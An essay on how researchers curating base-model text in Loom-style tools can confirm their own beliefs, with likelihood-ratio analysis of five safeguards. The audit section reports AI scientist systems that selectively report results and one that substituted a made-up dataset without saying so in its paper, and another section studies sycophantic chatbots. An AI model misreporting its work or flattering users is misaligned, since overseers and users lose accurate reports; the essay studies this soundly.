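# Safeguards against self-confirming generation for researchers who curate language model text

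## How curated generation can confirm its curator's beliefs

Self-confirming generation is a loop that can arise when a researcher, even an honest and careful one, thinks with the help of a language model. The researcher samples several passages, keeps the one that seems right, and has the model continue from there. The researcher's belief guides the choice, the chosen passage shapes the next output, and the researcher then counts that output as support for the belief.

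The practice developed around base models. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), in a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, describe a base model as a text prediction engine that takes a stretch of text and produces probabilities for what comes next. Developers usually turn such a model into an assistant like ChatGPT by training it further on examples of instructions and helpful conversation. A base model has not had this training, so when given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

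*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes how a program generates text with a language model. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program picks one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. Repeating this many times produces a passage, or continuation. Because the choice is random, a second run from the same starting text usually produces a different continuation, and keeping and extending all of them produces a branching tree. The tree hardly branches where the model puts more than 99% of the probability on a single token, and branches more where the probability is spread over many tokens.

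Loom is an interface for working with trees of generated text. Its maker, a researcher who publishes as janus, describes the work in an appendix to *Cyborgism* (2023), a post that recommends using base models to extend human thinking in AI safety research. Branching takes little effort, since one keystroke generates N continuations from any point in a document, according to the feature list socketteer published with the code for *loom*. Other keystrokes move between branches or edit, archive and delete them, and the program saves the tree as a file. The curator is the person who decides which continuations to keep and extend.

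### A session, step by step

Suppose a researcher suspects that organisations fail mainly because they stop writing things down. She writes a sentence in which a historian looks back on the collapse of a large firm, and asks a language model for four continuations. In the first, the firm has lost its records and nobody remembers why its machines were set the way they were. In the second, a price war ruins the firm. The third digresses into the historian's childhood, and the fourth contradicts itself. She picks the first, which is relevant and fairly well written.

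Loom adds the chosen continuation to the text, and she samples four more. The context (all the text from which the model predicts) now contains a paragraph in which lost records ruined the firm. In most of the new continuations, this is already established and only details vary, such as which records and whose memory. She chooses again after each paragraph, and after ten rounds she has two pages with a mechanism, a couple of vivid examples and perhaps a name for the phenomenon. Her ten choices of one in four come to twenty bits of selection, a measure of how much choosing she has done. She has written only one sentence herself, so it is easy to feel that the model arrived at her theory without any hint from her.

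But she gave it a hint at every branch point, because pruning a tree is a way of prompting. A base model works only from its context, and nothing in the context separates the words a person typed from the words the model produced. A passage she selected therefore affects the later text just as a passage she wrote would. Her choices don't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, but each choice changes the text from which the next probabilities follow. The price war is no longer in that text, so the model continues as if nobody had proposed it.

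The effect builds up because of how these models ordinarily generate text. *Cyborgism* explains that every generated token becomes evidence for the tokens after it, so one wrong answer in a text makes further wrong answers more likely. Similarly, once a passage has argued for a thesis, the rest of the document is likely to agree with it, because documents are mostly consistent.

### What janus reports

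What janus calls "manual iterative rejection sampling" is the procedure just described, done by someone with a lot of practice. janus generates N continuations, explores further down a selected branch, and deliberately chooses the next branch point, usually no more than a paragraph later. N averages under 5 but can rise above 100. janus doesn't set N beforehand but keeps sampling until a continuation is good enough, so selection is heaviest where the model was least likely to produce what the curator wanted. A reader of a finished branch can't tell whether a paragraph was the first of three attempts or the only success in a hundred.

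Most of janus's contribution consists of such choices. The written additions are small, often half a sentence or a single word. Selection can act on any property that varies between continuations, and janus uses it to control the text's direction as well as its quality. The largest single tree runs to about 10,000 pages and its longest branch to about 300, so someone who read only that branch would see about 3% of what the model had produced.

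This has happened with other users too. Reynolds and McDonell tested a similar interface with five people, who used GPT-3 to write the equivalent of thousands of pages of stories. They found that a human could cultivate coherent and interesting passages "through curation alone", and that curation easily kept a long narrative consistent. Five users writing fiction are a small sample, and the paper reports no comparison with uncurated text. Still, some of the consistency that a reader might credit to the model came from people discarding inconsistent branches.

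janus recalls using GPT-3 in 2020 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and retrying outputs one at a time. janus then built a web application that showed up to a dozen continuations of the same text side by side. At about that time, isolated flashes of insight in the writing became long chains of insight, increasingly about the machine itself, and characters in the stories began to work out that they were inside a simulation. At various points janus was almost convinced of one of two false explanations: that the company had updated the model to something more powerful, or that the model was learning from the interaction.

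The difference was the number of options at each choice. One character described a "Loom of Time", and a later branch supplied an operating manual for it that set out the tool janus had wanted. janus correctly concluded that this could not have happened without "synchronizing the simulation to my mind through the bits of selection I injected". Yet janus also writes that the system seemed to give back far more than went in. That impression is the danger, and janus had it despite understanding the mechanism better than almost anyone.

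The story is one person's recollection, written more than two years later, with no log of the rejected branches and no control session, so we can't tell from it how often curators fool themselves. But it does show that a model can seem to converge on a user's thoughts without changing, and that an informed user can come close to explaining this wrongly.

One commenter on *Cyborgism*, who had tracked branches with git, a tool programmers use to manage versions of code, warned of a state in which there is no barrier between one's own thoughts and the generated text. janus had felt this too, and had designed interfaces to bring it about. But janus said that seeing many continuations at once breaks the immersion somewhat, because it reveals each as arbitrary, one among endless others. So the tree that makes steering easy also lets the curator see that things could have gone differently. The exchange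 offers only impressions of whether this is enough to change what a curator believes.

### An essay and its ideas

janus also published a long essay on language and probability that shows what is at stake when the subject is serious. An OpenAI base model, code-davinci-002, produced nearly all of the words. janus supplied a heading, curated the rest in Loom and made occasional small edits. A note to readers disclosed all this, and warned that not everything in the essay was true.

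The note also said that janus was curating to find a path to certain concepts, which janus had never met in writing but believed were real because they were coherent. janus said that every passage that survived made some kind of sense, and asked readers to take janus's word that everything was there for a reason. One reader refused, pointing to an invented quotation from Richard Feynman and links that led nowhere. He said that the paragraphs became less clear the longer he looked at them. janus had already commented that several intelligent people had found the essay profound, and that nonsense could hardly have that effect on them. The reader responded by pointing to the history of crazy things that intelligent people have believed. He seems right about this, because a curator who selects for the feeling of revelation will get text that produces that feeling, whatever else it contains.

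According to janus, generating the tree behind this essay helped form and articulate ideas central to "Simulators", a series of posts that describes base models as systems that simulate many kinds of writers and situations without having goals of their own. Those posts shaped how many AI safety researchers think about language models, so it matters whether a self-confirming loop contributed to them.

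The evidence is mixed. In *Cyborgism*, janus states that GPT-3 did not directly help very much with writing "Simulators", but credits long exploration of the model as the source of the post's ideas. These statements are compatible, since a tool can help someone form ideas but do little of the drafting. But janus has also said that most of the ideas in the curated essay were janus's own, or too similar to them to be a coincidence, although janus had never told the model about them. In that case, the agreement between the essay and the later posts does not support either, because the curator went looking for certain concepts and would have found them whether or not they were true of language models.

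One idea in the essay does seem to have come from outside janus's own thinking. The essay compared sampling from a model to measurement in quantum physics, where each random outcome adds detail that the laws alone do not fix. janus had not applied this idea to physics before and later came across it in a book by the physicist Seth Lloyd. The book supports the idea better than anything inside the tree could, but it is not fully independent evidence because the model may have trained on it or on discussions of it.

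### Inspiration and evidence

Curation can still be a good way to get ideas. A chemist may take a hypothesis from a dream, and it doesn't matter how many other dreams she had, because she then tests the hypothesis in the laboratory. Curated text can supply hypotheses in the same way. janus uses it mainly for open-ended exploration and often relies on the model's inventions on purpose. According to janus, this exploration led janus to write in 2020 about why models do better when they produce reasoning step by step, about two years before the point became widely known. Other people could check the claim about step-by-step reasoning without seeing the tree it came from.

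The problem starts when a researcher treats generated text as evidence for an idea. They may do this without making an explicit argument, by feeling surer of a thought after seeing it come back in eloquent and apparently independent prose. janus mentions a running joke in which a collaborator suggests an idea and janus replies that GPT had suggested it days or months before. That reply is fine as a remark about where ideas come from, but it would be very weak evidence that the idea is right, because the model had produced so many pages and janus had been steering them.

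The strength of curated text as evidence also depends on the claim it is meant to support. A curated branch still shows that the model can produce such text after such a context, but not that it tends to, because the curator removed the cases that would show the tendency. Two pages of selected prose are almost no evidence about whether organisations fail for lack of records, unless they contain an argument or a fact that someone can check separately.

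### Who curates base models in 2026

The group is small. The download page for celeste's *Loom* (2023), the plug-in that brings branching to the note-taking program Obsidian, shows 6,302 total downloads across 59 versions, so it probably has far fewer regular users. Access to the models is uneven. *Getting Started with Base Models*, a guide by and for such users, lists code-davinci-002 as withdrawn and gpt-4-base as open only to researchers with private access. Some still had that access last summer, since *First Cloth* (2026) includes a small tree from June 9 with two gpt-4-base branches.

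Everyone else depends on models whose weights are public. Small ones can run on a home computer, but large ones need a host, which may stop serving them. According to OpenRouter's page *Meta: Llama 3.1 405B (base)* (2024), no provider on that marketplace has served the model since April 16, 2026. In the index that Blankvoort and Dingemanse draw on, some recent open releases, including OpenAI's GPT OSS and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, have no identifiable base model.

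Users also disagree about which models count as base models. Developers often end pretraining with an annealing stage, in which they lower the learning rate and may mix in instruction data, and the users' guide describes models that went through it as less useful for this work. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, a 398-billion-parameter model, is a checkpoint from before that stage, and the company's *Trinity Large* calls it "what many would consider a true base model". These details matter for the safeguards because a colleague who wants to repeat a session may find that the model is gone or was never open to outsiders.

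### Five safeguards

Each of the following proposals interrupts the loop at a different place.

- Logging the whole tree means keeping every continuation, including the rejected branches that the curator never extended or reported. It acts after the choice, when the curator reports the result, and lets others see what the choice was between.
- Fixing prompts in advance means writing down the prompts, the number of samples and the rule for reading them before generating anything, ideally in a dated record that nobody can alter (a preregistration). It acts at the start, before any output can influence the plan.
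- Blind selection hides from the person choosing which hypothesis or prompt a continuation belongs to. Third-party selection gives the choice to someone whose idea is not at stake. Both act at the choice itself.
- Sampling disconfirming framings means writing some prompts so that the model is likely to produce text against the curator's belief. It acts on the supply of continuations, so that there is something unwelcome to choose from.
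- Handing the idea to an outside reader means asking a colleague to judge it without having seen the prompts, the tree or the session. It acts at the end, where the curator passes from the text to a belief about the world.

Safeguards that fail usually sounded sensible too, so the fact that all five sound sensible is weak evidence that they work. A researcher can assess each one by asking whether it acts on the cause of the problem or only makes the problem visible, whether anyone has measured its effect, how large the effect was, and whether the measurement applies to curated text. The last question matters because much of the evidence comes from clinical trials, psychology experiments and the ordinary use of language models to label data. A judge who rates a patient's recovery makes one decision, which does not alter the recovery, whereas a curator makes hundreds of decisions, each of which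 changes what there is to judge next.

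## What probability theory says each safeguard can repair

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying someone's earlier odds by the ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards, so a ratio of 1.5 raises a probability from 50% to 60%, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

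Let H be the researcher's hypothesis that organisations fail mainly because they stop writing things down. A continuation supports H if the firm in it fails for lack of records. Suppose that, given her opening sentence about the historian, the model produces such a continuation with probability 0.3 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. The numbers in this example are invented, but they show where each safeguard works and where it stops working.

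### One continuation or ten

If she samples a single continuation, intending to report it whatever it contains, and it supports H, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5.

Now suppose she samples ten continuations and shows a colleague one that supports H. The colleague has learned only that at least one of the ten supported it. The probability of that is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ (about 0.97) if H is true and 1 − 0.8¹⁰ (about 0.89) if H is false, a ratio of about 1.09. A colleague who started at 50% should therefore raise the probability of H to about 52%. Even if the passage is identical to the one in the first case, it is much weaker evidence. The ratio falls towards 1 as the number of samples grows, and it is exactly 1 if she planned from the start to keep sampling until a continuation supported H.

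A full log repairs this. If three of the ten passages supported H, the likelihood ratio is (0.3/0.2)³ × (0.7/0.8)⁷, or about 1.33. If only two did, it is 0.77, so the log counts against H even though she has two supporting passages to show. The log also corrects for sampling until something is good enough, a habit janus describes. The ratio is 1.00 if the first success comes on the fourth attempt and 0.45 if it comes on the tenth. The reader needs to know how many attempts failed, but not when she had planned to stop.

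Blind selection also repairs this error. If someone who doesn't know about H picks one of the ten, and the pick has nothing to do with lost records, the chosen continuation is as good as one sampled alone and the ratio is back to 1.5. A blind judge can still fail the second condition, for example if stories about lost records read better than stories about price wars. If that makes a judge with many continuations to choose from twice as likely to pick any given supporting one as any given non-supporting one, the ratio drops to about 1.38.

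### A leading prompt

Suppose she rewrites her opening sentence so that the historian is already asking what happened to the firm's files. The model now produces a supporting continuation with probability 0.80 if H is true and 0.79 if H is false. She samples ten continuations and logs all ten, and eight of them support H. The likelihood ratio is (0.80/0.79)⁸ × (0.20/0.21)², which is about 1.00.

She has hidden nothing, but the log is still worthless as evidence for H. Even ten out of ten would give a ratio of only 1.13, less than one unselected continuation from the original sentence would give. If H is true and the results come out in the expected proportions, she would need about 1,330 continuations from the leading prompt to reach a ratio of 1.5, compared with about 14 from the original. Logging can't repair a biased prompt, because the prompt makes the expected results nearly the same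 whether or not H is true.

A complete log can even do harm here, because a reader who sees eight out of ten and assumes that the original probabilities still apply will calculate a ratio of about 20. The log should therefore include the prompt, but that isn't enough. No one can look up the probabilities 0.80 and 0.79, and measuring both would require one world in which H is true and another in which it is false.

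A researcher can compare prompts. If rewording one sentence raises support for H from a quarter of continuations to four fifths, the wording explains most of the support. Such comparisons are the main use of a disconfirming framing, but they have a limit. A prompt written against H might lower the probability of a supporting continuation to 0.06 if H is true and 0.02 if H is false, which gives one such continuation a ratio of 3. Another might lower the probabilities to 0.06 and 0.059, a ratio of 1.02. If H is true, both prompts yield support equally often, so she can't tell from her counts which one she has written.

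Committing to a prompt in advance, as in preregistration, stops a researcher from trying twenty prompts and reporting the one that agreed with her most. That would be the "one of ten" error with prompts instead of continuations. But committing to a leading prompt in advance doesn't make it less leading.

### Whether the text tracks the truth at all

The arithmetic above assumes that the model is more likely to write about lost records if lost records do ruin organisations. A base model learned from what people have written, so the assumption holds only to the extent that people wrote about lost records because of what happened to real firms. They may instead have written about them because a missing archive makes a good story. In that case, the model might write about lost records with probability 0.2 whether or not they ruin organisations. Every ratio above would then be 1, and no safeguard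 that works on the model's text could raise it.

The example also gives the wrong answer when the sample is large. Suppose she logs a thousand continuations from the neutral prompt and 300 support H. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of more than a trillion to one, but a language model's stories can't justify that much confidence in a theory about organisations. The mistake is to treat 0.3 and 0.2 as known exactly. A thousand continuations would establish precisely how often this model writes about lost records. After that, more continuations add almost nothing about organisations, because they all come from the same training text and share its errors.

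The difficulty disappears if her claim is about the model. A full log of continuations from a stated prompt is good evidence of what the model tends to write after that prompt, and needs no assumption about organisations.

### From a list to a tree

The ten continuations so far all followed the same sentence. A curator in Loom keeps one and continues from it, so the later continuations are not independent draws.

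In the first round of the researcher's session, one of four continuations supported H, so a complete log of that round has a ratio of 1.00. Suppose that keeping the supporting continuation raises the probability that a later one supports H to 0.90 if H is true and 0.89 if H is false. She samples four continuations in each of nine more rounds, and 32 of these 36 support H.

Her log now holds 40 continuations, 33 of which support H, and she has deleted nothing. The session still gives no reason to believe H, because the ratio is 0.98 when calculated with the probabilities that applied at each point. A reader who treats the continuations as 40 independent draws from the opening sentence will instead calculate a ratio of about 250,000.

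The log has to preserve the tree structure because continuations of the same context can be counted together, but later ones depend on what the curator kept above them. To repair this, the curator has to go back to the opening sentence and sample again, or extend the rejected branches as well. If she had continued from the price war, she would probably have got nine rounds of text about price wars, as confidently worded as those about lost records.

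Blind selection fixes only part of the problem. A blind judge may keep the price war as readily as the lost records, so the tree is no longer built to favour H. But whichever continuation the judge keeps, the text after it will tend to agree with it, so a reader who sees only one finished branch will still find a theory that seems to gain support with every paragraph.

### What bits of selection leave out

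Keeping one of N continuations is log₂(N) bits of selection, and these bits add up over branch points. The twenty bits in the researcher's session correspond to about a million possible paths. Keeping one of four continuations can make a continuation at most four times as likely as before, whatever the curator's reasons. Over the whole session, her choices therefore made the finished branch at most about a million times as likely as if the model had run alone.

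The average effect of selection is much smaller than the ceiling. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) studied programs that draw n outputs and keep the one with the highest score. They measured the effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier selection made an output, averaged over the outputs that selection yields. They proved that the divergence is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n in natural logarithms, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. When one output in four is kept, this limit is 0.92 bits, compared with a ceiling of two bits. They also extend the result to selection block by block, which is how a curator works. Adding up the limit over her ten rounds gives a divergence of at most 9.2 bits.

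The effect shrinks further when the options fall into a few kinds. In one of their examples, a model has two equally likely outputs and the selector prefers one. Drawing more samples makes the preferred output almost certain, but the shift never exceeds one bit, even though keeping one of a thousand samples would count as about ten bits.

This matters for H because the reader wants to know how far selection pushed the text towards lost records. If H is true, choosing from four continuations at the first branch point raises the chance of a supporting one from 0.3 to 0.76, a shift of 0.65 bits. At the tenth branch point the chance is already 0.90, and choosing from four raises it to 0.9999, a shift of only 0.15 bits. The count assigns two bits to each choice, and it omits the first choice's effect on later branch points, where it raised the chance of support from 0.3 to 0.90.

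The count also depends on which choices the curator includes. Suppose she keeps two paragraphs, looks at two hundred alternatives elsewhere in the tree, rejects them all, and returns to the first two. The path to those paragraphs has four bits, but she chose them from a much larger set. Choosing the best of twenty prompts adds another 4.3 bits, which no one records. The count also leaves out her edits and her choice of which session to publish.

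Publishing the total number of bits beside a text shows readers how strongly the curator could have steered it, but they need the rejected branches to find out which way she steered. A curator who always keeps the continuation with the fewest spelling mistakes uses as many bits as one who always keeps the continuation that agrees with her.

### When the belief chooses the data

In the examples so far, the researcher's belief affected which continuations she kept and how she worded a prompt. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a case in which the belief determines where the data come from. They give a short derivation for sycophantic chatbots, which tend to agree with their users.

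A user has seen some data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h\*, at random in proportion to these probabilities and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and returns new data, d₁, from the world. Over many rounds, a user who applies Bayes' rule to such data comes to favour whichever hypothesis best predicts the world.

A sycophantic chatbot instead draws d₁ from p(d | h\*), the data one would expect if h\* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates as usual:

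p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σₕ′ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

To get the average belief across many such users, we multiply this by the probability that a user receives d₁ and sum over every possible d₁. The probability of receiving d₁ is the sum of p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀) over every h\* that a user might have picked. This sum equals the denominator, so the two cancel. This leaves p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) summed over d₁, which equals p(h | d₀). The average belief is therefore the same as before the conversation, and by the same argument it stays the same in every later round.

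Suppose every user starts out 60% confident in H, and each data item supports H with probability 0.3 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false. A supporting item raises a user's confidence to 69.2%, and any other item lowers it to 56.8%. 60% of users tell the chatbot H and get a supporting item 30% of the time, while the other 40% tell it the opposite and get one 20% of the time. Overall, 26% of users get a supporting item, and average confidence stays at 60% whether H is true or false. If the data had come from a world in which H is false, the average would have dropped to 59.3%.

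Individual users become nearly certain, although as a group they learn nothing. Someone who sticks with H keeps getting support 30% of the time, as she would expect if H were true. After 200 items, 60 of which support H, she is 99.8% sure of it. Someone who sticks with the opposite becomes about 99% sure that H is false.

### Which assumptions hold for a curator

The derivation requires that the user doesn't know how the chatbot picks its data. A curator knows that she is choosing, but knowing about selection doesn't ensure that she corrects for it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows this with simulated users who reason perfectly. In the version closest to curation, the chatbot draws two true facts in each round and sometimes gives the user the one that better fits what she has just said. The user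 starts at even odds, and the simulation records whether she reaches 99% confidence in the false hypothesis within 100 rounds.

Even when a chatbot chose among true facts in this way in only a tenth of rounds, its users became falsely certain more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Users who knew that the chatbot might be selecting facts, but not how often, became falsely certain less often. Their rate was still above the impartial level when the chatbot selected facts in a fifth of rounds or more.

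Those users didn't know the rate of selection, which they could get from a log. A person who knows the exact selection rule and applies Bayes' rule will go from even odds to 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one case in 99. This standard result about likelihood ratios is a good reason to keep count. It doesn't cover feedback through the context, because Chandra and colleagues simulate new facts from the world in every round.

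Two other assumptions fail for curators, and both failures make the problem worse. Batista and Griffiths assume that the user picks h\* in proportion to her beliefs, so a user who gives H a 60% probability pursues the less likely idea 40% of the time. Researchers seldom choose projects at random like this. If every such user pursued H, their average belief in it would rise to 60.5% after one item, whether or not H is true.

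The chatbot in the derivation also supplies data that fit h\* only as well as h\* predicts, but curated text fits better. In one example, H is false and all the curators start with 60% belief in it. The 60% of curators who pursue H keep a supporting continuation whenever at least one of the four is supporting, and the rest keep an unsupportive one whenever they can. If everyone then treats the kept continuation as a single unselected draw, the average belief in H rises to 61.2% after one round. The two groups don't cancel out because a supporting continuation raises belief by nine points and an unsupportive one lowers it by only three. Curators as a group can therefore move away from the truth, whereas the users in the derivation only fail to approach it.

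It is also unclear how closely a base model's behaviour resembles the sycophantic chatbot's. Much of a chatbot's agreeableness probably comes from training on instructions and users' ratings, which a base model hasn't had. But Batista and Griffiths mention "coherence pressure", the possibility that a model trained to produce probable continuations may tend to produce examples consistent with the belief already in the text. That would apply directly to a base model, and it is similar to the feedback through the context described above. They suggest it as a topic for future work, and their own experiment used a chat model.

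### Five safeguards and four sources of error

The outside reader avoids these problems by not using the tree. Going by what she knows about organisations, a colleague might endorse the idea with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Her endorsement then has a ratio of 1.75, however bad the prompt was and however many branches the curator rejected. If she would endorse any well-phrased idea on the subject 70% of the time, true or false, the ratio is 1. If the curator asks five such colleagues and reports only that at least one agreed, the ratio falls from 1.75 to 1.08, by the same arithmetic used for the ten continuations.

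The table shows the most each safeguard could do if everyone carried it out properly. "Judgement of the result" means deciding what the finished text shows about the world.

| Safeguard | Choice of prompt | Choice of branch | Feedback through the context | Judgement of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging the whole tree | Reveals the prompt, and any discarded ones if the log includes them; doesn't remove their bias | Repairs it, if the reader counts the rejected branches | Reveals which context each continuation followed; doesn't make the draws independent | Lets other people judge again from the same record |
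| Fixing prompts in advance | Prevents a search for a favourable prompt; leaves a leading prompt as it is | Repairs it, if the plan fixes the number of samples and counts them all | Repairs it only if the plan takes every sample from the original prompt | Fixes what will count as support, whether or not the rule is a good one |
| Blind or third-party selection | No effect | Repairs it, if the judge's taste has nothing to do with the hypothesis | Removes the push towards the hypothesis; later text still agrees with whatever the judge kept | Helps only if the same judge also assesses the finished text |
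| Sampling disconfirming framings | Reveals how much depends on the wording; doesn't show how well the text tracks the truth | No effect, since the curator can still keep the weakest objections | Supplies an opposing tree for comparison; each tree still feeds on itself | Gives the curator a case against the idea to weigh |
| Handing the idea to an outside reader | Bypasses it | Bypasses it, unless the curator also selects among readers | Bypasses it | Repairs it, if the reader has independent knowledge of the subject |

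## Logging the whole tree: users' accounts and audits of records

Researchers can use a log to correct for selection if it contains the rejected branches and someone counts them. Keeping the branches is fairly easy, because Loom-type tools save most of a tree without extra effort. Counting them is harder, because a long session produces far more text than anyone wants to read.

### What a log should contain

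The researcher who suspects that organisations fail for lack of records would need to keep:

- every continuation at its place in the tree, including the ones she never read
- the exact context the model received each time, with every version of her prompt
- her own edits and insertions, marked as hers
- the model, its version and the sampling settings
- the time of each generation and each choice
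- which continuations she opened, and which one she kept
- the hypothesis she had in mind, and when it changed

The last item is easy to forget, but a reader can't count the supporting continuations without knowing what they are supposed to support. What she opened also matters, because if she generates a hundred continuations and reads only four, she has chosen one of four (2 bits), although the file makes it look like one of a hundred (6.6 bits). Knowing the model version would have helped janus in 2020, when one tempting explanation for the sudden flashes of insight was that the company had replaced the model. The settings include temperature, which controls how often the model departs from its most likely next token. At a temperature of zero, four continuations would normally be identical, so picking one would involve no selection.

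socketteer's Loom saves trees as JSON, a text format that other programs can read, and marks the passages that the curator has visited. But several of its ordinary commands damage the record. One deletes a passage. Another merges a passage with the one before it, which removes the boundary between them, and a third moves a passage to a new parent, so that it seems to continue a text the model never saw. If the curator edits a passage, she can save the new version as a sibling of the old one, but she has to use a separate command to do so. Loom also lets her attach hidden memory to any passage. This is text that the model receives but that doesn't appear in the story, so someone who reads only the story could take an idea she supplied for one the model came up with.

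The file may also have only one copy. socketteer's documentation for an alpha release warns that it saves data only locally. Someone pulled the tree in *First Cloth* out of a temporary folder minutes before it would have been lost. The tree is otherwise a good record because it labels each passage with the person or model that wrote it. For one continuation, it also gives a log-probability of −1.88, so a reader can see that the model had about a 15% chance of producing those words before anyone selected them.

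OpenLoom, a proposed standard, defines a common JSON format for trees so that users can move them between programs. This would make it easier for a colleague to open a curator's tree, but the exported file wouldn't include any branches the curator had already deleted.

### Reporting bits of selection

Some users publish a measure of how much selection they did instead of the whole tree. Commenters discussed this practice under "Janus' GPT Wrangling" (2022), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The post linked to a piece of fan fiction that janus had curated, and one reader couldn't tell how impressed to be without knowing how many branches janus had tried. He compared this to scientific studies that test many hypotheses without correcting for it. Another reader replied that janus usually states the bits of selection, counting a choice of one in four as 2 bits, and linked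 to a story that included this figure. He guessed that the fan fiction predated janus's code for calculating the number, and he wasn't sure that the number included text janus had typed in.

So the custom exists, but the only evidence that janus usually follows it is one commenter's statement. The opening note of janus's *language ex machina*, the curated essay with the invented Feynman quotation, gives no count.

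Another commenter objected that such a count leaves out choices made in branches the curator later abandoned. Someone replied that janus's number does describe the process, because it adds 2 bits for every paragraph chosen. But that number still covers only the paragraphs that survived. With the whole tree, a reader could also count the abandoned branches. Even that count would miss a later selection that a different commenter pointed out, in which Alexander chose which of janus's texts to show.

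Choosing among outputs can also be the smaller part of a curator's contribution. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, the essayist Gwern estimates how much he contributed to one picture made with the image generator Midjourney. He chose the best of four samples in five to ten rounds, which he puts at under 20 bits. The prompt adds up to 20 more, a style reference 9, and his earlier ratings of other pictures 13. Minor editing brings the total to at most 65 bits, so a report of his selection alone would leave out about two thirds. These are rough upper limits for an image, but a curator of text also writes prompts and makes edits.

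Gwern regards a high number of bits as a good sign, because it means that a person put information into a picture that would otherwise be generic. That is reasonable for an illustration, but it should be a warning to a researcher, because the more bits she put in, the less she can learn from the text about anything except her own preferences. A curator who thinks of bits as effort may report a large number with some pride and be no less confident in the result.

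### An audit of automated researchers

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) provides the closest experimental evidence on whether logs help a reader. It examines two AI scientist systems, which use language models to plan an experiment, run it and write the paper. One of them, The AI Scientist v2, resembles a curator because it explores a branching tree of experiments and repeatedly picks one to develop or report.

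They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and running many experiments but reporting only the one with the best test result. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audited the projects and classified each as having the fault or not. It received only the paper in one condition, and the paper, logs and code in the other.

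The auditor was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. Selective reporting of results is the fault closest to a curator's. The auditor caught 32% of these cases from the paper alone and 67% with the full record, while the false alarm rate hardly changed (25% and 27%). An alarm raised from the paper alone therefore multiplies the odds of selective reporting by about 1.3 (the likelihood ratio), and one raised from the full record by about 2.5.

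That is a real improvement, but the experiment has several weaknesses. It doesn't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code. The largest gain, from 45.5% to 80%, was for data leakage, which Luo and colleagues planted by altering the code and the logs to match. They also report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four faults, which is hard to reconcile with 200 projects per fault. The accuracies for selective reporting give a p-value of about 0.001, which is still good evidence of a difference. False alarms averaged 30% over the four faults. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the projects that such an auditor flagged would have it.

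One of their cases shows the value of logs more clearly than the averages do. A system called Agent Laboratory made up a dataset instead of using the one it had been given. Its logs recorded that it did this to speed up training or prototyping, but the finished paper didn't mention the substitution, so even a careful reader of the paper couldn't have discovered it.

The result probably carries over to curators in part. A base-model session also produces a finished text that doesn't show how it was made, and a record that does. But machine learning has rules that an auditor can apply, such as never choosing a model by its test score, while curation has no comparable rule for deciding whether a paragraph about a historian's childhood counts against a theory of organisations.

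### What complete records revealed in medicine

There is stronger evidence from medicine that a full record can change what readers conclude. Drug companies seeking approval in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of their trials, including unpublished ones. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared these files with the published literature for 12 antidepressants.

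The FDA had 74 trials on file and judged 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that Turner and colleagues considered misleadingly positive, and three appeared as negative or unclear. Someone who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged 51% of them positive. The drugs' average effect also looked about a third larger in the journals. The comparison exposed the gap even though Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held results back or journals had turned them down.

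A curator who publishes one branch is like a company that publishes only its successful trials. But the companies couldn't remove a failed trial from the FDA's files, whereas she can delete a branch from hers with one keystroke. The FDA's files also included the plan for each trial, so a reviewer could see which result the company had originally meant to count. Even so, the comparison didn't come out until 2008, and the FDA had approved the first of these drugs in 1987. Doctors who relied on the journals in the meantime didn't benefit from the better record.

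Prompt audits can reveal where published results depart from the records. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, comparing the reported outcomes with those each trial's researchers had specified beforehand. On average, a trial correctly reported 76% of its planned primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without disclosing the change.

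The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. Some journals published every letter they received and others published none, although all five officially endorsed the reporting standard that the trials had broken. The researchers, and usually the public, had access to the original plans, but this didn't prevent the changes, and finding the errors didn't ensure that anyone corrected them. A colleague who audits a curator's tree will need some way to make the result known, particularly if the curator disagrees with it.

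### Reading a very large tree

In both medical cases, outsiders had a manageable amount to read. janus's largest tree has about 10,000 pages. Reading it at two minutes a page would take more than 330 hours, or about eight working weeks. A colleague is unlikely to do this for an idea that may be wrong, so the log has to support a quicker way of checking.

A summary takes the least effort, but if the curator writes it, the preferences that shaped their choice of branch will shape the summary too. A language model could write it instead. The audit by Luo and colleagues suggests that a model can find faults in a long record when told exactly what to look for, though with many false alarms.

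Software can also report how many continuations the curator generated at each branch point, how many she opened, and which one she kept. If most paragraphs were chosen from three continuations and one was chosen from ninety, a reader will know to check that one first. But the counts don't show what she was steering the text toward.

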